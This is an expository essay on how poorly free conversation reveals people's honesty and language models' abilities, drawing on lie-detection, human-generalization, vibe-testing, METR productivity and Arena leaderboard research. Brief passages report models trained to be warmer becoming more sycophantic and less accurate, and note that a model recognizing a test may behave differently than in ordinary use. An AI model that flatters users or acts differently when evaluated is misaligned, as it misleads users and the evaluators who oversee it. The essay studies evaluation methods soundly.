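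Even these figures may be too high. In a 1981 meta-analysis, liars' voices were higher in pitch by 2.26 standard deviations, but by 2003, with more evidence, the estimate had fallen to 0.21. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a simulation study in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, suggests that publication bias and small studies have greatly inflated many of the published effects.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations against each other. They measured accuracy as the correlation between actual lying and judgments of lying, which is typically 0.21, and broke it into three parts:

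0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first part, 0.36, measures how well a set of cues predicts who is lying. The second, 0.63, measures how well the cues predict whom the judges will accuse, and it is higher when judges use the cues consistently. The third, 0.93, measures how closely the two predictions agree, and it would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues.

If people weighted the cues perfectly but were no more consistent, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would reach 0.36. In a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, the cues predicted the truth at 0.80 on average. If cues to lying were that good, people judging as they do now would reach an accuracy of about 0.47.

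Hartwig and Bond calculated the 0.93 by dividing 0.21 by the other two numbers, which assumes that whatever the cues miss about lying is unrelated to whatever they miss about the judgments. Under a different assumption, based on studies of other judgments, the figure would be between 0.73 and 0.86. That is still a good match, and the cues remain the weakest part, so the evidence favours the weak-cue explanation.

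People have wrong beliefs about lying, but they don't follow them closely. Their accusations correlated only weakly with eye contact (−0.15) and much more strongly with an impression that the speaker was incompetent (0.59). Hartwig and Bond therefore recommend increasing the differences between liars and honest people instead of teaching judges which cues to watch.

### Can software do better with the words alone?

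A computer can consistently weigh many weak cues at once. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to classify written or transcribed statements as truthful or deceptive. Across 3,653 classifiers and 97 datasets, the average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a base rate of 50%. People who score the content of statements by hand with an established checklist reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues see signs of a ceiling at 70–75%.

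Many of the datasets make the task too easy, which may help explain how classifiers scored 20 points above unaided human judgment even though the cues are weak. About a quarter of the reports used collections of reviews in which the genuine ones came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A classifier can do well on these by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart, even if it has learned nothing about lying. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. The predicted accuracy was 62% for experiments conducted offline, as most of the older psychological ones were, though with a wide confidence interval (45% to 76%). Testing a classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on also lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

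When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the classifiers' predicted accuracy was 83.6%, which is lower than the 90% they would have achieved by always guessing that kind.

Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical methods. This doesn't tell us much about current models, because the literature search ended in March 2025 and the analysis included only 12 reports on large language models. Most researchers had also prompted a general-purpose model without training it for the task. The average of thousands of attempts is not an upper limit, so "ceiling" may be too strong a word. Still, these classifiers had only the statement itself and couldn't ask questions or check facts.

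### The presumption of honesty

Levine's *truth-default theory* gives a broader account of why people miss lies. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, Levine writes that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. This is sensible because most communication is honest and checking everything would be exhausting, but it leaves people open to the occasional lie. The presumption is also hard to overcome. In Levine's first experiment on the subject, judges still tended to believe what they heard after researchers had made them highly suspicious.

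Levine explains the 54% average accuracy by proposing that most people lie well, but a few transparent liars usually give themselves away. Some people also look more honest than others, but this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. If 13% of liars always gave themselves away, and judges believed everyone else 61% of the time, they would recognize 61% of truths and 47% of lies, which matches Bond and DePaulo's averages. But the averages would be the same if every liar gave off the same faint signals, so they don't show which explanation is right.

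Levine also describes a *probing effect*, in which listeners are more likely to believe an answer if they hear someone question the speaker about it, though their judgments are no more accurate. Interviewers get a similar false sense of having learned something from a conversation. An interviewer who asks a few follow-up questions and hears plausible replies may therefore trust a liar more.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a liar from demeanor alone. When researchers asked people to recall a lie they had discovered, most described finding evidence or hearing a confession, often days or months later. Bond and DePaulo consider this a limitation of lie-detection experiments, in which judges must decide on the spot and can't look anything up.

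### Questions that produce useful answers

The best evidence that people can detect lies comes from experiments in which an expert chose the questions. *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) describes interviews with students who had had a chance to cheat. According to *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014), 33 students took a difficult quiz with cash prizes, each with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers. When the researcher left the room, four students cheated by looking at the answers.

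An expert interrogator then spoke to each student for about four minutes. The interrogator asked how they had known the answers they got right, how someone might cheat, and what their partner would say when interviewed next. The interrogator also threatened an investigation if anyone had cheated to sabotage the study, but suggested that cheating for money wouldn't be so bad. All four cheaters confessed, nobody confessed falsely, and the interrogator judged all 33 students correctly.

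So few students cheated that anyone who called every student honest would have scored 88%, which makes a score of 100% less remarkable. The researchers also showed tapes of the interviews to 136 other students. Jarrett reports that these viewers were 92.7% accurate, but the study's published abstract gives a mean of 79.1% and a median of 83.3%.

Whether 79.1% is good depends on which tapes the viewers saw, and the abstract does not specify this. If they saw all 33, calling everyone honest would have been more accurate. But 83.3% is five out of six, so each viewer may have judged only a few tapes. If half of those showed cheaters, 79.1% would be far better than guessing.

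A second experiment provides better evidence because the groups were closer in size. Five U.S. federal agents interviewed 89 students, and in 40 cases the student or the partner had cheated. Calling everyone honest would have been right only 55% of the time. The agents were right about whether cheating had occurred in 97.8% of interviews, and 34 students who watched a random sample of 36 interviews were right 93.6% of the time.

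Confessions account for most of this success. The agents obtained 34 confessions to the 40 acts of cheating, and no false ones. Someone who believed every confession and every denial would have been right about 83 of the 89 interviews, or 93%, which is almost exactly how well the viewers did. So the agents' main skill was getting cheaters to confess, and the viewers hardly needed to tell lies from truth. This kind of questioning may work less well where confessing would have much worse consequences than it had for these students.

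The agents had different styles and no common script, and their interviews lasted from 3 to 18 minutes. But they all knew the situation and had a plan for getting useful answers, so an interview can be effective without asking everyone the same questions.

The choice of question can make a large difference to how well people detect lies. The National Communication Association describes a comparison in which interviewers first asked people whether any cheating had occurred. Judges were right 50% of the time or less when the interviewer followed up with "Why should I believe you?", but 70% of the time when the interviewer asked what their partner would say. Honest people often struggle to explain why anyone should believe them, so they look guilty. They can easily predict what their partner will say because they know that neither of them cheated, whereas a cheater has to guess whether the partner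 will tell.

In a series of experiments reported in *Diagnostic Utility*, Levine, Blair and Clare (2014) found that accuracy ranged from 32%, which is worse than chance, to 73%, depending on the set of questions asked. Some questions misled federal investigators but not students, so experienced questioners can't assume that their favourite questions work. Levine's *Active Deception Detection* concludes that merely talking to someone or asking them questions produces about the same accuracy as watching them.

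Other researchers plan questions to strengthen the cues to lying. *Outsmarting the Liars* recommends questions that demand more mental effort from liars than from honest people. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which this approach reached 71% accuracy, against 56% for standard interviews. Levine is sceptical of theories that depend on cues, partly because their supporters can explain away any failure to find cues by saying that the questions weren't demanding enough or that too little was at stake. Both sides agree, however, that ordinary questions aren't enough.

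### Holding back a known fact

Knowing the situation helps people detect lies even when they only listen. In a 2001 study, students' accuracy in judging interviews was generally near chance, but it was 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), a summary of Levine's review of the research, reports that useful context can raise accuracy to as much as 75%, and expert questioning to as much as 77%.

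The highest figure in that summary, 85%, is for the *strategic use of evidence*, in which the interviewer withholds a relevant fact and checks whether the other person's account contradicts it. Suppose a security camera shows an employee entering a stockroom on the evening of a theft. The interviewer first asks for an account of the evening, then asks whether the employee went near the stockroom, and mentions the camera only at the end. An employee who went in to fetch a coat has no reason to hide it, but a thief may well deny having been there. If the interviewer had started with the recording, the thief could have made up an innocent reason for being there.

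This works even if the thief is calm, because the interviewer checks the answer against the recording and doesn't have to judge the thief's manner. The question about the partner has a similar advantage, because honest people know something that makes it easy to answer. Lie detection seems to succeed when interviewers have independent facts and plan questions around them, not when they ask more questions in the hope that a liar will look nervous.

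The method requires a reliable fact that the other person doesn't know the interviewer has, and an honest person may contradict that fact because they forgot going into the stockroom. A low base rate of lying also makes accusations less reliable. If the method recognized 85% of lies and 85% of truths, and 10% of people were lying, only about 39% of accusations would be right. That is much better than 12%, but an interviewer who finds a contradiction should still ask for an explanation and look for a second fact before accusing anyone.

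## Which of these findings should carry over from people to language models?

The case against judging language models by free conversation is an argument from analogy:

- Interviewers who talk freely with people often misjudge them, for reasons that researchers have identified.
- The same reasons apply when someone talks freely with a language model.
- So free conversation should lead people to misjudge models too.

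The research on hiring and lie detection supports the first premise. The second is less certain, because the reasons for the findings have different origins. Some come from the interviewer, who makes sense of almost any answer and lets weak impressions dilute good evidence. Others come from the procedure, which has few questions, different ones for each candidate, and no scoring rule. Both kinds should carry over almost unchanged, since the tester is still human and the procedure is the same.

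But some of the reasons depend on the candidate, and a model is very different from a person. Several of the differences should make conversation less informative, while others give testers advantages that no job interviewer has.

### Fluency and charm

An interviewer can infer a little about a person's other abilities from a fluent answer, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But developers train chatbots to converse fluently, and nearly all the leading models now do it well, so fluency does little to help an evaluator choose between them.

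Fluency still impresses people. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the simple chatbot ELIZA in 1966, warned how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting et al., 2025) traces this to an early tendency to treat anything that converses as if it had a mind. In one study it describes, one-year-olds watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped back. When the box rotated to one side, the babies looked that way too, as if following a person's gaze.

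Charm may even be a misleading sign. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after extra training that made their replies warmer. The warmer versions were more sycophantic, and their error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 higher on questions that invite common misconceptions and 4.9 higher on trivia. A tester who preferred the warmer version would have chosen the less accurate one, though these tests did not measure which version people would prefer.

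### Answers that follow the tester

Job applicants tailor their answers to the interviewer, but with a model, the wording of a single question can be enough to draw out the answer the tester expects. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a language model then in development, was sentient. He told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. Reinecke and colleagues suggest that such questions confirmed what Lemoine already believed. A sceptic who worded the question the other way might well have got the opposite answer. In a free conversation, the tester's expectations can therefore influence both the model's answers and how the tester interprets them.

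Expectations formed before the conversation also matter. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a page describing a model from the same family. The page described the assigned model accurately for a third of them, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest. They then worked with their assigned model to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

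Before using the model, people who expected a better one than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not its description. However, the quality of people's work didn't predict how their opinions changed (standardized coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two rating scales), whereas whether the model had met their expectations did (0.47 and 0.50). Frequent chatbot users were no less susceptible to the description's influence.

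GPT-5 scored the quality of the work, but its scores correlated with human raters' at only about 0.30, about as well as the raters agreed with one another. That much noise could hide a modest link between quality and opinion. People's ratings also moved in the right direction with use, so they did learn something from the conversations. Still, a tester who knows which model is the new flagship starts with a bias that an hour of chat may not remove.

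### Do a model's strengths cluster?

Krishnan argued that job interviews work because human abilities go together, whereas nobody yet knew which of a model's abilities do. Researchers have measured part of this, and benchmark scores correlate more strongly across models than test scores do across people. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found that a single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in models' scores, compared with 40–50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer found 90% on five benchmarks, though for only 19 models.

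Progress over time explains some of the correlation between models' benchmark scores. If we tested children aged six to sixteen together, reading and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at both. Similarly, when a sample includes models from several years, the newer ones are better at almost everything. Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The 64% figure comes from only four models, so the decline may be due to chance.

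A model that impresses a tester in one field is probably above average in others. An hour of chat may therefore be enough to rank an old and a new model correctly, even if the tester asks about the wrong things. This correlation is much less useful for predicting which tasks a particular model will fail, because every benchmark could rank the models in the same order even if all of them failed at something a child can do.

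When interviewers predict a person's failures, they can rely on a shared sense of what is hard. The evidence on whether this works for models is mixed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the time a person needs for a task accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success on it. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asked models to predict the results of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on the questions that human experts had rated easier. But *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found only a modest correlation, 0.28 to 0.42, between a word puzzle's difficulty for people and models' failures on it. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated marking, found that the answers human markers disagree about aren't necessarily the ones models mark badly.

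How hard people find a question is often a useful guide to how hard a model will find it, but the guide can fail on easy questions, where people trust it most. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models did better on questions that people find easy, but that even large models had no range of easy questions that they answered without mistakes. Someone testing a model therefore can't safely skip the easy questions after it solves a hard one, though an interviewer could reasonably do so with an applicant.

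### What people conclude from a few answers

Testers can't ask a model every question, so they have to generalize from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people do this the *human generalization function*. The function takes one question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns a person's belief about whether the model will answer the second question correctly.

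If people generalize badly, a more capable model can be less accurate in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user treats the first as a calculator, asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. Impressed by the second, the user asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds and gets 200 right and 100 wrong. The second model's accuracy in use is only 67% because the user trusted it too widely.

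To measure how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey with questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and then estimated again. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers increasingly selected pairs that they expected would. They collected 18,972 judgements. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones did.

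They then trained BERT, a small and older language model, to predict these changes, and used its predictions in place of people's beliefs about eight models: Alpaca, three sizes of Llama-2, StripedHyena, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each question, let *y* be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let *b* be the person's belief that it will. The score for that question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

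where α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. A user with a given α should rely on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). The researchers averaged these scores over pairs of questions and rescaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

When α is 1, so that the user relies on the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models (0.569) and Alpaca lowest (0.466). When α is 99, so that the user needs 99% confidence, Alpaca scored higher (0.392) than GPT-4 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose to give them.

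But the reversal is very small. With α at 99, the score is roughly how much people would doubt the model, on average, on questions it gets wrong. That was about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. This one-point difference, based on 500 sampled question pairs and simulated beliefs, is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. The similarity of all eight models' scores matters more. By these estimates, people would give any of the models a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it gets wrong.

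Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of whether models are harder to judge than people. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions without knowing which came from people and which from models. Their predictions about people were better calibrated. The more confident they were that a person would answer correctly, the more often that person did, but this relationship was much less clear for models. The result supports the second premise fairly directly, because the same participants judged both people and models on the same kinds of question. However, the human answers came from just 15 people.

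### Projecting human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people make such errors because they assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. With pupils, this assumption makes mistakes on easy problems very revealing. Suppose a strong pupil fails 5% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, while a weak pupil fails 30% and 80%. The weak pupil is six times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem but only twice as likely to fail a hard one, so a teacher is right to worry more about mistakes on easy problems.

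The same inference didn't work for ChatGPT 3.5, which Dreyfuss and Raux tested in August 2023 on 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average adult. But it failed about a fifth of the problems however hard people found them, so its mistakes on easy problems were no more informative than its mistakes on hard ones.

In the first experiment, 222 people predicted whether a randomly chosen person would solve a problem, and 911 predicted whether ChatGPT would. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who fail a problem, predicted success fell by 6.5 points for the person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. So people understood that ChatGPT differed from a person, but not by how much. They also lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

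In the second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to assign a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw after each decision whether it had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of both the easier and the harder problems, while humans solved 78% of the easier ones and 23% of the harder ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the harder set. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". In the first group, 55% settled on the best policy, compared with 73% in the second. Each group had fewer than 60 people, and giving the AI the easier problems led to only about one extra mistake in ten. Still, a human-like manner seems to have made people's expectations less accurate even after a good deal of feedback.

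Dreyfuss and Raux then tested the idea with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some parents saw reasonable mistakes, the kind a person might make, and the others saw stranger mistakes that were equally useless. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install one is a reasonable mistake, while advice about baby food is a strange one. Afterwards, 49% of the parents who had seen reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Only about 15 people in the first group (3.3%) and 6 in the second (1.3%) went on to use Dewey.

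Dreyfuss and Raux consider people's stronger reaction to strange mistakes an error, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful. But an experiment with a single chatbot can't show that strange mistakes are an unreliable sign of quality in general, because chatbots that make more of them might also be worse overall. The experiment does show that the strangeness of a mistake affects people's trust separately from how useless the answer is, and this could easily sway a tester who sees only forty answers.

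### Projecting human choices

People also expect models to make the choices a person would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) describes an online experiment from January 2025 in which 300 Americans made nine economic decisions and then predicted what an AI, GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. An accurate prediction earned a bonus.

| Decision | People's average choice | People's average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
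|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal pays each player more | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to people's own average than to GPT-4o's. On a scale where 0 means the prediction matched the human average and 1 means it matched the model's, the results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Individuals also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 more tokens than average predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more.

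Experience with AI didn't seem to help, as participants who had used it more were no more accurate. Experts may have the same problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the tendency to see models as human-like is deeply ingrained among researchers too, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that human-like answers can lead researchers to expect models to generalize as people do.

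In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 other people to predict what humans would choose. These participants projected their own preferences about as much as the first group, but their predictions were far more accurate. They expected people to give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the true average was 20. The two samples differed in age and other respects, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that people project their own preferences onto both humans and models, and that this works better for humans because people resemble one another.

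All these models are now old, and current models may differ from people in other ways. The findings about how people judge are likely to last longer. A more important limitation is that none of these experiments included a free conversation. Vafa's participants saw one answer at a time, Dreyfuss and Raux's saw selected results or transcripts, and He's saw no answers. An hour of questioning could correct participants' expectations or entrench them.

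### Advantages no interviewer has

A job interviewer gets one conversation with a candidate, who will remember it and may be having a bad day. Someone testing a model can erase the conversation and start again, run many copies at once, or change a single word to see whether the answer changes.

Testing a model repeatedly reveals faults that a single session can miss. *Beyond accuracy* assessed twelve models as tools for medical assessment, running each one three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. The study also cites a re-evaluation of leading models, which found that a single-run ranking ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs in 83% of cases.

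*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on ten versions of each test case and counted a success only if the model passed all ten. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 scored 96% by the ordinary measure and 88% by this strict one, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, scored 83% and 40%. If failures occurred at random, the strict scores would have been only about 66% and 16%. So the failures must be concentrated in particular test cases, and a tester can find those cases by asking in enough different ways.

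Repetition also helps to distinguish a lack of ability from a misunderstanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model may fail a test because of the question's format, just as a child may fail because of the question's wording. Models often get neither the instructions nor the practice trials that human participants often get. A tester can rephrase the question for a fresh copy of the model and see whether it still fails.

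The greatest advantage is that a tester can try the model on the job itself. A company that wants help with customer emails can give the model last month's 2,000 emails and compare its replies with what the staff did. The company then has much less need to guess from a conversation or to know which abilities go together. Where this isn't possible, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) offers an alternative to intuition. It rates a task's demands with 18 written rubrics, then uses the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on tasks it hasn't tried.

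Most of these advantages favor structured evaluation, because asking a model the same question a thousand times requires a tester to decide in advance what to ask and how to score the answers. Free conversation benefits too, since a tester can return to an earlier point and try another question, and several testers can interview identical copies. But repeating a structured test doesn't fix every problem, because a model that recognizes the test may behave differently in every run than it would in ordinary use.

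### Five predictions

If the second premise is broadly right, we should expect the following:

1. Testers who chat freely with the same models will agree about large differences in capability but not about small ones. Their impressions will add little to a prediction of performance at work based on tests that resemble the work, and testers who have both may predict worse than the test scores alone. This is wrong if an hour of chat improves the prediction as much as another good test would.

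2. After a free conversation, people will be too confident about tasks that humans find easy, compared with tasks that humans find hard. A statistical forecast based on written ratings of the tasks will predict the model's failures better than they do, and frequent users will do little better than beginners.

3. Telling testers that a model is the newest flagship will raise their opinion of its ability, and so will making its replies warmer without making them more accurate. Hiding the model's name will remove the first effect but not the second.

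4. Testers who judge a model's honesty by its manner in an open conversation will do little better than chance when half of its statements are lies. They will do much better if they know a relevant fact and plan their questions around it. This is wrong if skilled testers can reliably tell lies from truths without any independent facts.

5. Free probing will reveal more kinds of unexpected fault per hour of work than a fixed suite, and different testers will find different ones. But the number of faults they find will be a poor guide to how often those faults occur in ordinary use. The first part is wrong if a fixed suite of the same cost finds most of the same faults.

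## How accurate are informal impressions of what a model can do?

No published study seems to have had people chat with several models, write down what they expect of each, and then see how the models perform at work. Less direct evidence suggests that people who use AI every day can be badly wrong about how much time it saves them, though they may have some idea of which tasks it helps with. Their impressions are probably most accurate about whether a model suits them.

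### What vibe testers look for

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers from social media. Nearly all were technical people, and 92% used AI tools daily. Of the 51, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

The 86% isn't strong evidence against benchmarks, because the question covered every model a person had ever used. If only one model in ten felt different from its scores, someone who had tried 20 models would have an 88% chance of having used at least one of them. The survey also doesn't show whether the scores or the impressions were wrong.

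Survey respondents most often tested models by trying tasks from their own work and by comparing answers side by side. As criteria for judging the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work. The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and videos. Based on these and the survey, they defined vibe testing as testing models with personal prompts and judging the answers by personal criteria. Prompts differ in, for example, the type of task and how much the user leaves unsaid. Criteria include correctness, tone and the mental effort of reading the answer.

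They then tested whether personalizing both parts changes which model comes out ahead. They wrote profiles of four imaginary users and had GPT-5.1 rewrite 100 standard programming problems to suit each one. Pairs of models answered the problems. If only one answer was correct, it won. Otherwise, AI judges used the user's profile to decide which answer that user would prefer. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

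The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model.

| Prompts | Beginner student | Intermediate learner | AI researcher | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 1% | 8% | 91% |
| Personalized | 77% | 55% | 43% | 58% |
| Reworded only | 6% | 2% | 10% | 93% |

Personalizing the prompts reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner, while just rewording them changed little. The judging criteria mattered at least as much. On the same original prompts, GPT-5.1 won 1% of comparisons when judged by the intermediate learner's criteria and 91% when judged by the advanced developer's.

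GPT-5.1 often gave short solutions, while the smaller model explained its answers at length, like a tutor. When both answers are correct, even a mild preference for explanation can decide nearly every comparison the same way, so such lopsided figures don't mean that one model was much better. The effect was much smaller for some pairs of models. Qwen3-32B beat the smaller Qwen3-14B 54% of the time for the beginner, with or without personalized prompts.

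The three AI judges in the table were the two models being compared and Qwen3-14B; no real users chose between the models. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons from the study. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement was low on the personalized prompts, which made up only eight of the 32. The reversals may therefore partly reflect the judges' own preferences.

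The experiment also didn't compare its results with any later outcome. It measured which answer a simulated user would prefer immediately, and a real user might regret that choice after a month of work. So it supports the claim that a vibe test's result depends on the tester's prompts and criteria, but it can't show how accurate the result is.

### Feeling faster

Time saved is easier to check. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments with software developers to measure it (METR, 2026).

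In the first study, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, as the blogger Dubach (2026) points out.

These developers had much more evidence than an hour of chat provides, because they had used AI on their own work and seen the results. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, and they couldn't find out by redoing it, since they already knew how. Similarly, someone who chats with only one model doesn't know how another would have answered. Giving both models the same prompt lets them compare the quality of the answers, but it doesn't show how much time AI saves over months of work.

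METR's 2025 result is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Those ten took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it, because those tasks might be randomly assigned to be done without AI. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and then struggled to say how long each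 task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but its data are only weak evidence of how much. It is now changing the study's design, and one option is to give everyone fixed tasks.

The first experiment is good evidence that experienced users can be wrong about the size, and even the direction, of AI's effect on their work, but it doesn't show that today's enthusiasts are wrong. Those who felt AI helped them most were the most likely to stay out of the second experiment or hold back their best examples, and some of them may have been right about how much it helped.

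Weak evidence also suggests that developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up most. Before each task was randomly assigned, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by TFD (2026), reanalyses the data using these predictions. It estimates that AI sped up work by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If that difference is real, developers are better at ranking tasks by how much AI will help than at estimating how much time it will save.

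Asking more people doesn't settle how large the benefit is. In an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that a project doesn't need.

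Survey respondents, looking back to March 2025, thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The first experiment was under way at that time, and it found that developers were slower with AI. Both findings could be true, since the survey asked different people a different question, but it had no measured outcomes against which to check their answers.

METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two questions. It could see the public work of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. METR leans towards thinking this knowledge made them more accurate, though it may also have made them too cautious.

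### Averaging thousands of votes

A public voting leaderboard such as Arena keeps the free questions but adds structure to the way it combines people's judgements. The Bradley-Terry model finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, the probability that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)),

where *a* and *b* are the two models' ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means 53%. The ratings also allow comparisons between models that have never met. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C about 76% of the time.

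Averaging removes much of the noise in individual opinions. If two models are about equally good, the estimated difference between their ratings has a standard error of about 55 points after one tester's 40 comparisons, about 11 points after 1,000 votes, and about 3.5 after 10,000. Hiding the models' names should also reduce the influence of reputation, which raised people's ratings of a model in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues.

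But averaging votes can't remove a preference that most voters share, just as averaging interviewers' ratings doesn't help if they all favor fluent talkers. If most voters prefer long, neatly formatted answers, collecting more votes only measures that preference more precisely. The same is true of a taste for flattery, which contributed to the overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Arena can statistically adjust its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, but such adjustments can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure.

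Averaging votes can also hide disagreement. If half the voters judged like the intermediate learner in the table above and half like the advanced developer, GPT-5.1 would win about 46% of the votes against the smaller model on the original prompts. The leaderboard would show the two models as nearly equal even though each group strongly preferred a different one, so a reliable ranking could still be a poor guide for either group.

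Companies can also influence the ranking through the models they submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. It counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, chance alone will make the highest rating about 20 points too high on average.

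New votes for the published version will gradually correct this error. They won't help if the versions differed in style and the company published the one voters found most charming. That version really does win more votes, but it may not be the best at anything else.

### When a company's own staff are the judges

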